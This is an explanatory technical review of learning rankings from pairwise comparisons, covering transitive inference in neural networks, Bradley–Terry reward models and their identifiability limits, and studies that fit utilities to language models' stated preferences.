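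Feature learning does help with a related task, transitive equivalence, in which a network learns that A matches B and B matches C, and has to infer that A matches C. Subtracting one item's rank from another's can't represent matching, because swapping the items reverses the sign of the difference but doesn't change whether they match. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) found in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* that networks with fixed features failed on unseen pairs in this task, while networks that learned their features succeeded. So we can't say in general whether feature learning makes a network's inferences about unseen pairs more reliable.

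Kay and colleagues show that how networks rank unseen pairs can depend heavily on details of training. They trained 100 simple feedforward networks on seven items, and all 100 ranked every unseen pair correctly. They then trained recurrent networks, which can hold information in memory, and showed them the second item only after a delay. They trained 200 of these networks in each of ten training set-ups, and every one learned all its training pairs.

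| Initial weights and penalties | All connections trained | Input connections fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Small weights, strong penalties | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Small weights, weak penalties | 200 of 200 | 181 of 200 |
| Medium weights, weak penalties | 198 of 200 | 165 of 200 |
| Large weights, no penalties | 192 of 200 | 110 of 200 |
| Largest weights, no penalties | 162 of 200 | 65 of 200 |

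Each entry is the number of networks that ranked every unseen pair correctly. In the worst set-up, two thirds of the networks misranked at least one unseen pair despite perfect training results. Penalties seem to help here, unlike in the task with an exception. Small initial weights did best, which is a little surprising because they usually encourage feature learning. The weakness that Lippl and colleagues found may therefore not affect every type of network.

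A network may also have to combine rankings that it learned separately. Suppose it learns A over B over C over D, then E over F over G over H, and finally D over E. The last comparison joins the two lists into one order from A to H, but a simple network that adjusts only the ranks of D and E won't learn that order. If each list starts with ranks of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, training on D over E raises D to 0.5 and lowers E to −0.5. C stays at −0.5 and F at 0.5, so the network ranks F above C. It also now ranks D above C, reversing what it had learned. To get both pairs right, it has to move the rest of each list along with D and E.

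The networks in *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly* can join two lists in this way. Their connections change as they learn each new order, and the researchers first trained them on thousands of episodes with different items. But every training episode ended with questions about all possible pairs, so training had already given the networks plenty of evidence that orders are transitive.

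### Comparisons in the weights and in the prompt

A language model can get comparisons from its training, which stores them in its weights, or from the prompt. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares these two sources using small transformers (the type of network used in language models) and images of seven handwritten characters.

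In the first version, the characters had the same order throughout training. The network trained only on neighbouring pairs, but it ranked unseen pairs better than chance at every distance and was more accurate when the characters were further apart.

In the second version, every example had a new random order. The prompt listed all the neighbouring pairs with their answers, and in training the question was always about one of those pairs. The full order could be worked out from the list, but the network instead learned to find the matching pair and copy its answer. On other pairs, it did no better than chance unless the pair included an item from one end of the order, which it could get right without transitive inference.

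Geerts and colleagues point out that the unseen pairs are ambiguous unless something biases the network toward transitive answers. The network could answer every training question by copying. When they added questions about non-neighbouring pairs to training, the same kind of network learned to rank those pairs from the prompt.

A network trained to infer linear functions from examples in the prompt could also do the ordering task without further training. It ranked unseen pairs, was more accurate when the items were further apart in the order, and showed no sign of the copying mechanism. Training on linear functions had apparently made it more likely to place the items along a line.

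They found a similar effect in seven large language models, which had to answer yes or no without reasoning first. All but the smallest did better when told to imagine the items on a number line than on a circle, where an order can wrap around. The difference was largest when the prompt contradicted common knowledge, for example by ranking goldfish above dolphins and dolphins above whales in size, so that the models couldn't rely on facts learned in training.

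### Why distance can help or hurt

If a network stores a rank for each item, items far apart in the order are easier to compare because their ranks differ more. Suppose neighbouring ranks are one unit apart, and each time the network retrieves a rank, the result has a random error with a standard deviation of one unit. This is Thurstone's model with equal spreads. The errors don't grow with the distance between the items, so they reverse the answer less often when the items are far apart.

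Now suppose the network has no stored ranks and works through the comparisons one at a time, from A over B to B over C and so on. If it handles each link correctly 80% of the time and guesses whenever it gets any link wrong, its accuracy falls as the two items get farther apart in the ranking, because each extra link is another chance to make a mistake.

| Places apart | Accuracy with stored ranks | Accuracy step by step |
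|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 90% |
| 2 | 92% | 82% |
| 3 | 98% | 76% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 63% |

Step-by-step reasoning has the advantage of working on items the network has never encountered, whereas stored ranks are useful only after the network has learned them.

Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, tested whether people and language models show both patterns. Forty people learned one order of seven items with feedback. The researchers then tested them on those items with no useful comparisons on screen, and on new items with the neighbouring comparisons in view. For the familiar items, accuracy rose with distance and response times showed no clear change. For the new items, accuracy fell with distance and people took longer to answer.

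In one study, language models answered questions about pairs of items from familiar orders, such as countries by population, and from new ones, such as the heights of people named in the prompt. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with the distance between the two items in familiar orders but fell with it in new ones. To reach 90% of their best accuracy, 18 of 19 models needed more written reasoning for new orders than for familiar ones, and more for distant pairs in the new orders than for close ones.

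These patterns suggest which method a model is using but don't prove it. Russin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models did better on distant pairs even when the order came from the prompt. A model might in principle turn the comparisons in its prompt into temporary ranks and then compare those ranks, as the network trained on linear functions seems to do.

The two methods can also give conflicting answers. Russin and colleagues trained a small transformer on data in which one order was very common, then gave it prompts that reversed that order. When it answered immediately, it mostly followed the stored order. With enough reasoning steps, it switched to the order in the prompt, and pairs farther apart in the order needed more steps. A model that has learned an agent's usual preferences could make the same mistake if the prompt describes different ones and it answers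 after too few reasoning steps.

Reasoning step by step has its own drawbacks. Tong and colleagues trained small transformers on several separate chains of items to decide whether a directed path led from one item to another. They trained the networks on pairs up to a certain distance apart and tested them on pairs that were further apart.

Some networks answered immediately, while others first listed the items in the second item's chain. As the number of chains grew, the networks that answered immediately got much worse on items that were farther apart, because they had relied on patterns specific to the training pairs, while the networks that listed the items stayed accurate. Longer chains were harder for the networks that listed the items, because the relevant item was harder to pick out from a long list. Doubling a network's width (how many numbers represent each item) doubled the length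 of chain it could learn if it answered immediately, but increased it by only about 40% if it listed the items first.

The wrong pairs in this experiment always came from different chains. A network could therefore pass the test by detecting that two items belong to the same chain, without determining which ranks higher. Inferring a preference between two states requires determining both whether the comparisons connect them and, if so, which one ranks higher.

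Tong and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they fine-tuned language models to judge whether statements in logic were true. Models that wrote out a proof first did better when the statements were varied and the proofs fairly short. On the problems with the longest proofs, models that answered immediately did better by as much as 50 percentage points, largely because the proof-writing models often failed to finish. The proof-writing models all learned from proofs the researchers supplied, so these results may not apply to models that develop their own way of reasoning through reinforcement learning.

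## Reward models trained on human comparisons

A reward model is a network that scores the responses a language model might write. Developers train it on records, each containing a prompt, two responses and a choice between them. In the standard method, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, the network reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. Developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly, so the reward model has to rank many responses that nobody has compared.

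In reward modeling, the states are responses, and most of them appear in only one comparison. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) notes that N responses often come with only N/2 comparisons. Chatbot Arena, by contrast, had over 1.7 million comparisons for 130 language models, so each model appeared in more than 26,000 on average. *ResponseRank* uses the public dataset MultiPref, which has 5,323 prompts and 10,461 distinct responses, or just under two per prompt.

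The comparison graph is therefore a collection of separate pairs. If the learner gave every response its own free utility, it could not rank any unseen pair, and its estimate of the gap within each pair would be infinite. A reward model can do better only because it scores all responses with the same weights. As *ResponseRank* explains, networks tend to learn smooth functions, so a network that has learned A over B will usually also score A above a response that closely resembles B. Similar pairs also take the place of repeated choices. If people choose the shorter answer in 75 of 100 similar pairs, a network that can't memorize each pair will give the shorter answer about a 75% chance of being chosen in each one.

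### A constant for each prompt

Suppose A and B are poems written for one prompt, and C and D are programs written for another. As in the first section, people have compared only A with B and C with D. Adding the same constant to both programs' scores can therefore move C from below A to above it without changing how well the scores fit the comparisons.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, proves that adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt never changes the choice probabilities. A high score therefore shows that a response is better than others to the same prompt, but not that it is good. This is a problem if a developer wants to discard every response below a fixed score or find the prompts that a language model answers worst, but not if the developer uses the scores only to choose between responses to the same prompt.

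A trained network will still rank A and C, but the ranking depends on the network's form. Suppose it scores responses by a weighted sum of clarity, completeness and a third feature that is 1 for programs and 0 for poems. The third feature never differs within a prompt, so the choices can't determine its weight, which depends instead on its initial value and on any penalties used in training. Removing the feature may make the ranking of A and C identifiable through the span condition, but this assumes that poems and programs are equally good if they are equally clear and complete.

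This is why *ResponseRank* warns about scoring a poem against a program. The paper's method also learns from how strong each preference is, but it has the same limitation, because adding a constant to both programs' scores doesn't change the strength of either preference.

Preference strength can still improve a reward model in other ways. Measuring it by the agreement among MultiPref's four annotators raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points. It also matched the standard method's accuracy with about 30% fewer pairs. Response times didn't help, possibly because the annotators were also answering other questions about each pair.

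### What a network can learn from separate pairs

Sun and colleagues prove that a reward model can learn from comparisons even if no response appears twice. They assume that a language model has already turned each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers, and that the true reward is a smooth function of this list. A second network learns the function from the choices. As the number of comparisons grows, the network's predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones, and its reward differences approach the true differences across most of the embedding space. The proof also assumes that choices are rarely near-certain and that training gets close to the best possible fit.

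The guaranteed improvement can be extremely slow. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound on the prediction error shrinks in proportion to

n^(−(1 + α)β / ((1 + α)β + d)),

where n is the number of comparisons, β measures how smooth the reward is, and α measures how rare near-certain choices are. If α = 1, β = 2 and d = 100, the exponent is −4/104, so halving the bound takes 2²⁶, or about 67 million, times as many comparisons. Language models' embeddings usually contain thousands of numbers. Networks may learn much faster than this if the reward depends on only a few directions in the embedding, but the theorem doesn't explain why reward models work with tens of thousands of comparisons.

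The theorem also measures error on pairs like those in the training data. Sun and colleagues conclude that the learned reward approaches the true one up to a single additive constant. But if every comparison is between responses to the same prompt, the bound still allows a different constant for each prompt.

They also argue that a reward model doesn't need accurate choice probabilities, as long as it ranks responses correctly. They therefore tested a simpler method, which labels each response as a winner or loser and trains a classifier on one response at a time. A response's score is its log-odds of winning. Like the Borda count, this score depends on which opponents each response faced. In their simulations, the classifier usually did better than the Bradley–Terry model, but did worse when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

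### Comparing responses to different prompts

Judges can link two prompts more directly by saying whether a poem answers one prompt better than a program answers the other. Sun and colleagues tested such comparisons as part of more than 12,000 experimental setups, which covered six language models and two datasets and varied the error rate, the amount of data and the way pairs were chosen. Existing reward models replaced human judges and made more errors when two responses had similar scores. To test each new reward model, the researchers had it choose the best of 500 responses to a prompt, then scored its choice with the simulated judge.

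With 40,000 comparisons, pairing responses from random prompts produced better reward models than pairing responses to the same prompt, probably because a language model's responses to one prompt are often about equally good, so a judge comparing them makes more mistakes. Suppose the rewards of responses to one prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A judge who chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model then picks the better response 67.5% of the time. If the average reward also varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, the judge is right 72.5% of the time for pairs from different prompts.

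Two further experiments support this explanation:

- When each same-prompt pair contained the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, the resulting reward models were often of little use, and pairing across prompts helped substantially.
- When each same-prompt pair contained the best and worst of ten, pairing across prompts made much less difference.

Randomly chosen responses to the same prompt differed in score about as little as the middle-ranked ones, so ordinary datasets probably have this problem too.

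These results don't show that a reward model can correctly rank a poem against a program, because each test involved only responses to the same prompt. The simulated judge is also a limitation, because if it had learned only from choices between responses to the same prompt, its scores would contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which the new reward model would copy. People might also find it hard to compare responses to different prompts consistently.

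In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) studied which pairs are most worth labelling. They applied the matrix M from the section on features to the last layer of a reward model. Of the eight selection rules they compared, two based on classical experimental design did best. Allowing pairs from different prompts also made labelling significantly more efficient.

### When no scores fit the choices

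The Bradley–Terry model may not fit people's choices. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what a reward model learns in that case. The paper starts from how often people prefer one response to another for a given prompt, without assuming that scores produce those frequencies.

They first show that the model fits exactly if the winning and losing responses for each prompt come independently from two separate distributions. The score of a response is then

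r = ln(its share of winners / its share of losers).

For example, a response that makes up 6% of winners and 2% of losers has a score of ln 3. It beats a response that is equally common in both groups 75% of the time, or with odds of 3 to 1. Conversely, any frequencies that fit the model could have come from two such distributions. Independence fails if someone produces the winner by editing the loser, so the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong for datasets built this way.

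If no scores fit the true frequencies exactly, training with unlimited data converges to the scores whose predicted probabilities have the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence from those frequencies. The divergence measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts outcomes that follow another, and it is zero only when the two match. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so the final scores depend on how often each pair is compared.

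The earlier example from Xing shows how much this can matter. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. Suppose the learner has unlimited data and sees A–C and B–C comparisons equally often.

| How often A–B appears, relative to each other pair | Score of A | Score of B | Prediction for A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.40 | 2.00 | 17% |
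| Equally often | 0.98 | 1.11 | 47% |
| Twice as often | 1.09 | 1.00 | 52% |

C has a score of zero in each case. The learner ranks A first only if A–B appears more than about 1.4 times as often as each of the other pairs.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the convergence result with two sets of simulated choices. One followed the Bradley–Terry model and the other did not, but both had the same best-fitting scores.

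| | 128 comparisons | 131,072 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Error in scores, model correct | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Error in scores, model wrong | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Error in choice probabilities, model correct | 6.9 points | 2.8 points |
| Error in choice probabilities, model wrong | 10.2 points | 6.6 points |

The learned scores approached the same values whether the model was right or wrong. But the predicted probabilities remained much less accurate when the model was wrong, and more data can't remove the part of this error that comes from the model.

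### The connectivity degree

Even if the model is right, training pairs may say little about test pairs. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with the connectivity degree. Take any two score functions, f and g, that the reward model could learn, and let Δf and Δg be the score differences they give to a pair. In its general form, the connectivity degree is the smallest possible value of

(average of (Δf − Δg)² over training pairs) / (average of (Δf − Δg)² over test pairs).

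A low value means that two functions can nearly agree on the training pairs but disagree widely on the test pairs. If two functions agree on every training pair but not on the test pairs, the value is zero, and even unlimited training data would not determine all the test differences. The value is 1 when the training and test pairs come from the same distribution.

In the tabular case, each response has its own free score. If the test covers all responses evenly, the connectivity degree is proportional to the spectral gap of the comparison graph. For seven states and a test on all 21 pairs, it is 1 if people compare every pair equally often, 0.5 if the comparisons form a star, and 0.10 if they form a chain. It is zero if the comparisons form separate pairs. Unlike effective resistance, which applies to one pair, the connectivity degree depends on the worst case over all possible scores.

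In the linear case, the score is a weighted sum of features. The connectivity degree is then the smallest eigenvalue of

Σ_test^(−1/2) Σ_train Σ_test^(−1/2),

where each Σ is the average of δδᵀ over the pairs, and δ is a pair's feature difference. This shows whether the training pairs vary in every direction that matters for the test. Unlike M, it doesn't depend on the choice probabilities.

The earlier states have features A = (2, 0), B = (1, 0), C = (0, 2) and D = (0, 1). The training pairs are A–B and C–D in equal numbers, and the only test pair is A–C. If f and g differ by 1 in the first weight and −1 in the second, they disagree by 1 on each training pair but by 4 on the test pair. No other difference in weights gives a lower ratio, so the connectivity degree is 1/16. The connectivity degree would be zero if the model had a free score for each state instead. A more flexible model can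 never have higher connectivity than a simpler one it includes, because it allows f and g to disagree in more ways.

The learner ranks a pair correctly if its error in the score difference is smaller than the true difference, or margin. Pukdee and colleagues combine this fact with the connectivity degree, λ, to prove that, with high probability,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − D × complexity / (k²λ)

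for every positive k. D is a constant, and the complexity term grows with the flexibility of the model and shrinks with more data. The guarantee is therefore strongest when margins are large and connectivity is high.

### Tests of margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues tested these predictions on 16 simulated items, which served as both prompts and responses. They set the true scores with a known function, so they could vary the margins and connectivity.

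They first spaced the scores evenly without changing the ranking, which made the smallest margins larger. Accuracy rose, especially for small datasets and for pairs whose scores had been close.

Next, they kept the true scores fixed and varied which responses appeared as losers. Connectivity was highest when losers came from nearly the whole range of quality. It was over 100 times lower when losers were almost always the worst responses, and over 600 times lower when they were almost always the best. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy, because the connectivity degree reflects the two functions that are hardest to tell apart, and the true function may be easier to learn.

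Finally, they chose the losers specifically to increase connectivity. This improved accuracy only when the margins were large, and couldn't compensate for very small ones.

They also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets. Every model used the same fixed embeddings from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and learned only the weights of a final linear layer. The test pairs all came from UltraFeedback, and another reward model supplied the preferences.

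| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety, while UltraFeedback covers more general instructions. This mismatch probably explains their low connectivity and accuracy. HH-RLHF also combines judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, so hidden context may have contributed to its errors.

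SHP had the highest connectivity, but accuracy was lower on SHP than on UltraFeedback. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to UltraFeedback's larger margins, since a small error in the scores is less likely to reverse a large difference. Connectivity alone can't predict accuracy because it measures how errors carry over from training pairs to test pairs, not how large an error must be to change a ranking.

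The evidence for this explanation is limited. The table shows margins the reward models learned, not true margins, and four datasets are too few to separate the effects of margin and connectivity from other differences, such as label quality. The low connectivity for UltraFeedback is also surprising, because connectivity is 1 by definition when training and test pairs have the same distribution. Some of the gap may arise because the smallest eigenvalue is hard to estimate with thousands of embedding features. The order of the four connectivity values is probably more informative than their size.

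### Labels on single responses

Another way to link separate pairs is to ask people whether each response is good, acceptable or bad. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) use these ratings, which they call anchor labels, to train a model in which opinions of each response follow a bell curve with its own average, r, and spread, s, as in Thurstone's model.

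As with other utilities, comparisons alone leave the zero point and scale of these values undetermined. Anchor labels settle both by fixing two thresholds, τ₁ between bad and acceptable and τ₂ between acceptable and good. Let z₁ and z₂ be the shares of people who place a response above each threshold, converted to standard deviations of a bell curve. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

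Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. For poem A, 84% of people say it is at least acceptable and 50% say it is good, so z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0. Its average and spread are both 1. For program C, the shares are 98% and 16%, so z₁ is about 2 and z₂ about −1. Its average is 0.67 and its spread is 1/3. The learner can therefore rank A above C and predict that people would choose A about 62% of the time, even if no chain of comparisons links them and they share no features.

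This works only if "good" means the same thing for poems and programs. If people are stricter about programs, the two thresholds differ, and the learner again has an unknown constant for each kind of prompt. If every response has the same known spread, a single threshold is enough.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets in which annotators often disagreed. One version, which used a Llama model of about three billion parameters and was trained on MultiPref, scored 78–82% accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, depending on the source of the anchor labels. The Bradley–Terry model scored 72% when trained on the share of annotators who preferred each response and 76% when trained on the majority's choice. The bell-curve model without anchors scored 73%. Using only half the anchor labels reduced accuracy very little.

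The improvement was less consistent on PPE-P, a second benchmark. After training on MultiPref, two of the three anchor versions scored 56% and 58%, compared with 59% for the first Bradley–Terry model. Anchors improved accuracy on PPE-P when the models were trained on another dataset, HelpSteer3.

The anchor labels in these experiments came from an existing reward model or from language models used as judges. Some of the improvement may therefore come from information those models supplied, which the methods without anchors didn't receive. Both benchmarks also compare only responses to the same prompt, so the results don't show whether anchors correctly rank responses to different prompts.

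*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also uses coarse quality labels, but for a model that predicts the probability of each quality category. Fang and colleagues' method separates a response's average quality from how much people disagree about it. When they used their reward model to choose the best of several responses, penalizing disagreement led to choices that a stronger reward model scored higher.

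## Language models' own preferences, estimated from a sample of pairs

Researchers also apply these methods to language models. They ask a model which of two outcomes it would prefer, treat its answers as choices and infer utilities from them. "Preference" here means only a pattern in the answers, whatever produces it. A language model can answer thousands of questions in an hour, but a few hundred outcomes still form too many pairs to ask about each pair repeatedly.

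### Choosing 9,000 pairs out of 125,000

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time, asked which state the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair ten times in each order and used the share of the 20 answers that chose each state as its choice frequency.

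The order of the options matters because some models favour one letter. When OpenAI's GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. But it chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000 in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that answering "A" in both orders indicates indifference. Averaging over the two orders counts such answers as choosing each option 50% of the time, and this made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices.

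They then fitted Thurstone's model, with a separate average and a separate spread for each outcome. They chose the pairs adaptively:

1. Compare every outcome with the same number of randomly chosen others, and fit the model.
2. Among the pairs not yet asked, look for outcomes with similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far.
3. Ask about a random batch of these pairs, fit the model again, and return to step 2.

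The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. By default, Mazeika and colleagues ask about 2N log₂ N pairs for N outcomes, which here is about 8,970, or 7% of the total. They report that selecting pairs adaptively led to more accurate predictions of choices than selecting the same number at random. This makes sense because chains of comparisons are least informative about outcomes that are close in the ranking.

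The method also has an optional last step, which adds the fitted model's own confident predictions for unasked pairs to the data and refits the model. This can't correct a wrong prediction, because it adds no new information about the language model's choices.

If the utility model is right, 7% of the pairs should be plenty. Each outcome is compared with about 36 others on average. Suppose the language model splits its answers 18 to 2 in every pair. Under Bradley–Terry, each link has a resistance of 1/(20 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.56. In a well-connected graph, the resistance between two outcomes with 36 links each is about 2/36 of this, or 0.031. The standard error of their log-odds is the square root of that, about 0.18. A 90% frequency corresponds to log-odds of 2.2, so an error of this size would rarely reverse a clear preference.

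This calculation assumes that the 20 answers are independent and that an outcome's utility is the same in every pair. If something about a particular pair of descriptions biases the answers, asking the same question 20 times won't average out the bias.

### Cycles and held-out choices

Mazeika and colleagues tested the second assumption by looking for cycles and by predicting choices on pairs they had left out of the fit. In the largest models they tested, under 1% of triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. GPT-4o's utilities predicted 92.0% of its held-out choices, compared with 50.3% for a simulated chooser that answered at random. Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test tended to have more predictable choices.

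They also trained linear probes, simple predictors that take a model's internal activations as input, to estimate each outcome's utility. The probes did little better than chance for a small Llama model but came close to the accuracy of the ordinary fit for a 70-billion-parameter one. Because a probe works from activations, it could in principle rank a description that had appeared in no comparison.

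These models dated from early 2025 or earlier. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They used four separate lists of outcomes. Three lists described saving some number of people of a given religion, animals of a given species or people from a given country, and the fourth contained political policies. For each list, they set aside a random 5% of the pairs before choosing any comparisons, then tested the fitted utilities on those pairs.

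| List | Outcomes | Average accuracy | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religions | 168 | 98.6% | 97.6–100% |
| Animals | 156 | 93.7% | 91.6–95.9% |
| Countries | 150 | 93.4% | 89.1–95.2% |
| Policies | 136 | 92.1% | 88.9–95.8% |

The average over all 28 combinations of model and list was 94.4%. This is strong evidence that a language model's answers about a sample of pairs can predict its answers to the same kind of question about other pairs. The sample was denser than in the original study, typically about 4,500 pairs out of 9,180 to 14,028.

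Some of these predictions were easy, however, because the fitted utilities within each religion, species or country rose almost perfectly with the number saved. A learner could get many pairs right just by picking the larger number. This may be why accuracy was highest for religions, where the numbers went up to 1,000, and lowest for policies, which had no numbers.

Random held-out pairs also rarely contain two outcomes with similar utilities. Suppose a method correctly sorted 150 outcomes into ten equal groups, from best to worst, but ordered the outcomes within each group at random. Two randomly chosen outcomes would be in the same group about 9% of the time, so the method would order about 95% of pairs correctly. An accuracy of 94% therefore doesn't show that the fitted utilities can rank two similar outcomes. A test restricted to pairs with similar fitted utilities would be more informative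 about this.

Accuracy also depends on what counts as a choice. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* uses questions that let a model express either of two values, such as dramatic craft or respect for copyright, and an automatic grader scores how strongly the answer expresses each. Bradley–Terry rankings of these values correctly predicted from 62.4% of held-out comparisons for OpenAI's o4-mini to 88.1% for xAI's Grok-4. For some models, then, a single ranking predicts only a little better than chance which value an answer will favour.

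### Outcomes as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman mainly wanted to know whether a model would work harder for an outcome it ranks highly. They gave each model a writing task and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry was judged the best. In two otherwise identical versions of the prompt, the outcome came from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's own ranking.

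The tasks were essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. Three other language models compared the two entries in both orders without seeing the sponsor's promise, and the majority decided. Just over half of the 8,400 comparisons ended in ties, which the win rates below exclude.

| Difference between the two prompts | Win rate of the first | 95% interval |
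|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome or low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| High-utility outcome or funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort or no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

High-utility outcomes made no clear difference to the writing in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Effort instructions improved it in 25 of them, so the models could write better than they did by default, and the judges could detect the improvement. The win rate also didn't rise reliably with the gap between the two utilities. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

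The models did write worse entries when winning would fund something harmful, so they weren't ignoring the sponsor. But Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, not because of where they fell in each model's ranking. Most of the low-utility outcomes in the main test were still good, such as saving a single person. An outcome may need to be bad before it affects the writing, though the policy list did include proposals that the models strongly disfavoured, such as a total ban on abortion.

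Predicting effort from utilities also requires two assumptions that predicting another choice doesn't. The model must act as though better writing makes the outcome more likely, and the outcome must affect how the model writes. A chooser could rank outcomes consistently without meeting either condition. For example, a person might have firm views about which of two charities is better but do equally good work whichever one their employer supports.

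Held-out accuracy can't test these assumptions, because the held-out pairs come from the same questionnaire as the rest. Rewording the questions doesn't test them either. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities stayed much the same across seven languages and different option labels, and when the prompt included long stretches of unrelated computer code, but the model was still choosing between two described outcomes in every case.

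The fitted utilities predict some other kinds of choice. In a separate test, Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. Recommending a charity resembles choosing between two outcomes much more than writing a better essay does.

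*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) studies language models in games where players' own interests conflict with those of the group. It estimates how much weight the models give to their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Estimates from 15 standard questionnaires and choice tasks didn't consistently predict what the models did in the games, but estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others. The method also allows for limited planning and random lapses, so it doesn't treat every poor move as evidence of a preference.

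Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking is not evidence of goals that motivate a model in other settings. Their results support this for writing quality in the models they tested, which did not include the most capable ones available. The rankings predicted 94% of the held-out choices, so the results don't show that they are meaningless.

### One ordering or several

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) question whether each outcome has a single utility even within one questionnaire. They suggest that a language model, which learns from text by millions of people, may answer according to different preference orderings at different times.

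Researchers gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. The models had to choose which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities was larger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The researchers tested all 1,225 pairs in each task, in both orders and with four wordings.

They then measured how far the frequencies fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. For comparison, they simulated a chooser whose frequencies depend only on the gap between two items' Borda counts, following the rising curve that best fits the data. The real shortfall was larger than the simulated one for nearly every model and task. The shortfall remained when they analysed each wording and order separately, so it didn't come from mixing different prompts. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male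 executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found, because frequencies can violate strong stochastic transitivity without forming a cycle. The two studies also used different models and items.

The test also doesn't rule out the utility model that Mazeika and colleagues used. It rejects a single ordering with equal noise for every item, but their model gives each outcome its own spread. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and spreads of 3, 0.5 and 0.5. The chooser takes A over B 63% of the time, B over C 92% of the time and A over C only 74% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 92% for the last pair, yet all three frequencies come from one ordering. A genuine cycle, like the one with the athlete, is stronger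 evidence because no choice of averages and spreads can produce it.

Chawla and colleagues instead propose a mixture of up to five orderings. For each answer, the language model in effect draws one ordering at random, then either chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model or, with some probability, flips a coin. To test the mixture, they left out all the answers for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted how often each option was chosen in those pairs. The mixture matched or beat the single-ordering models in most cases. It helped most with half-lives and the runaway car, and made little or no difference for jokes and city populations.

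This is good evidence that one Bradley–Terry utility per item can miss something that affects unseen pairs. However, the researchers didn't compare the mixture with a single ordering that has separate spreads, so part of the gain might come from uneven noise. They also measured errors in the predicted frequencies, which doesn't show how often the mixture changed the predicted winner.

Several orderings don't explain all the violations either. For some of the models, the next table shows the effective number of orderings in the fitted mixture and how much the average shortfall exceeded the simulated one. The effective number is 1 when a single ordering has all the weight.

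| Model and task | Excess shortfall | Effective number of orderings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, runaway car | 0.078 | 4.89 |
| OLMo 3 7B, half-lives | 0.077 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B, half-lives | 0.041 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B, runaway car | 0.033 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, city populations | 0.017 | 2.18 |

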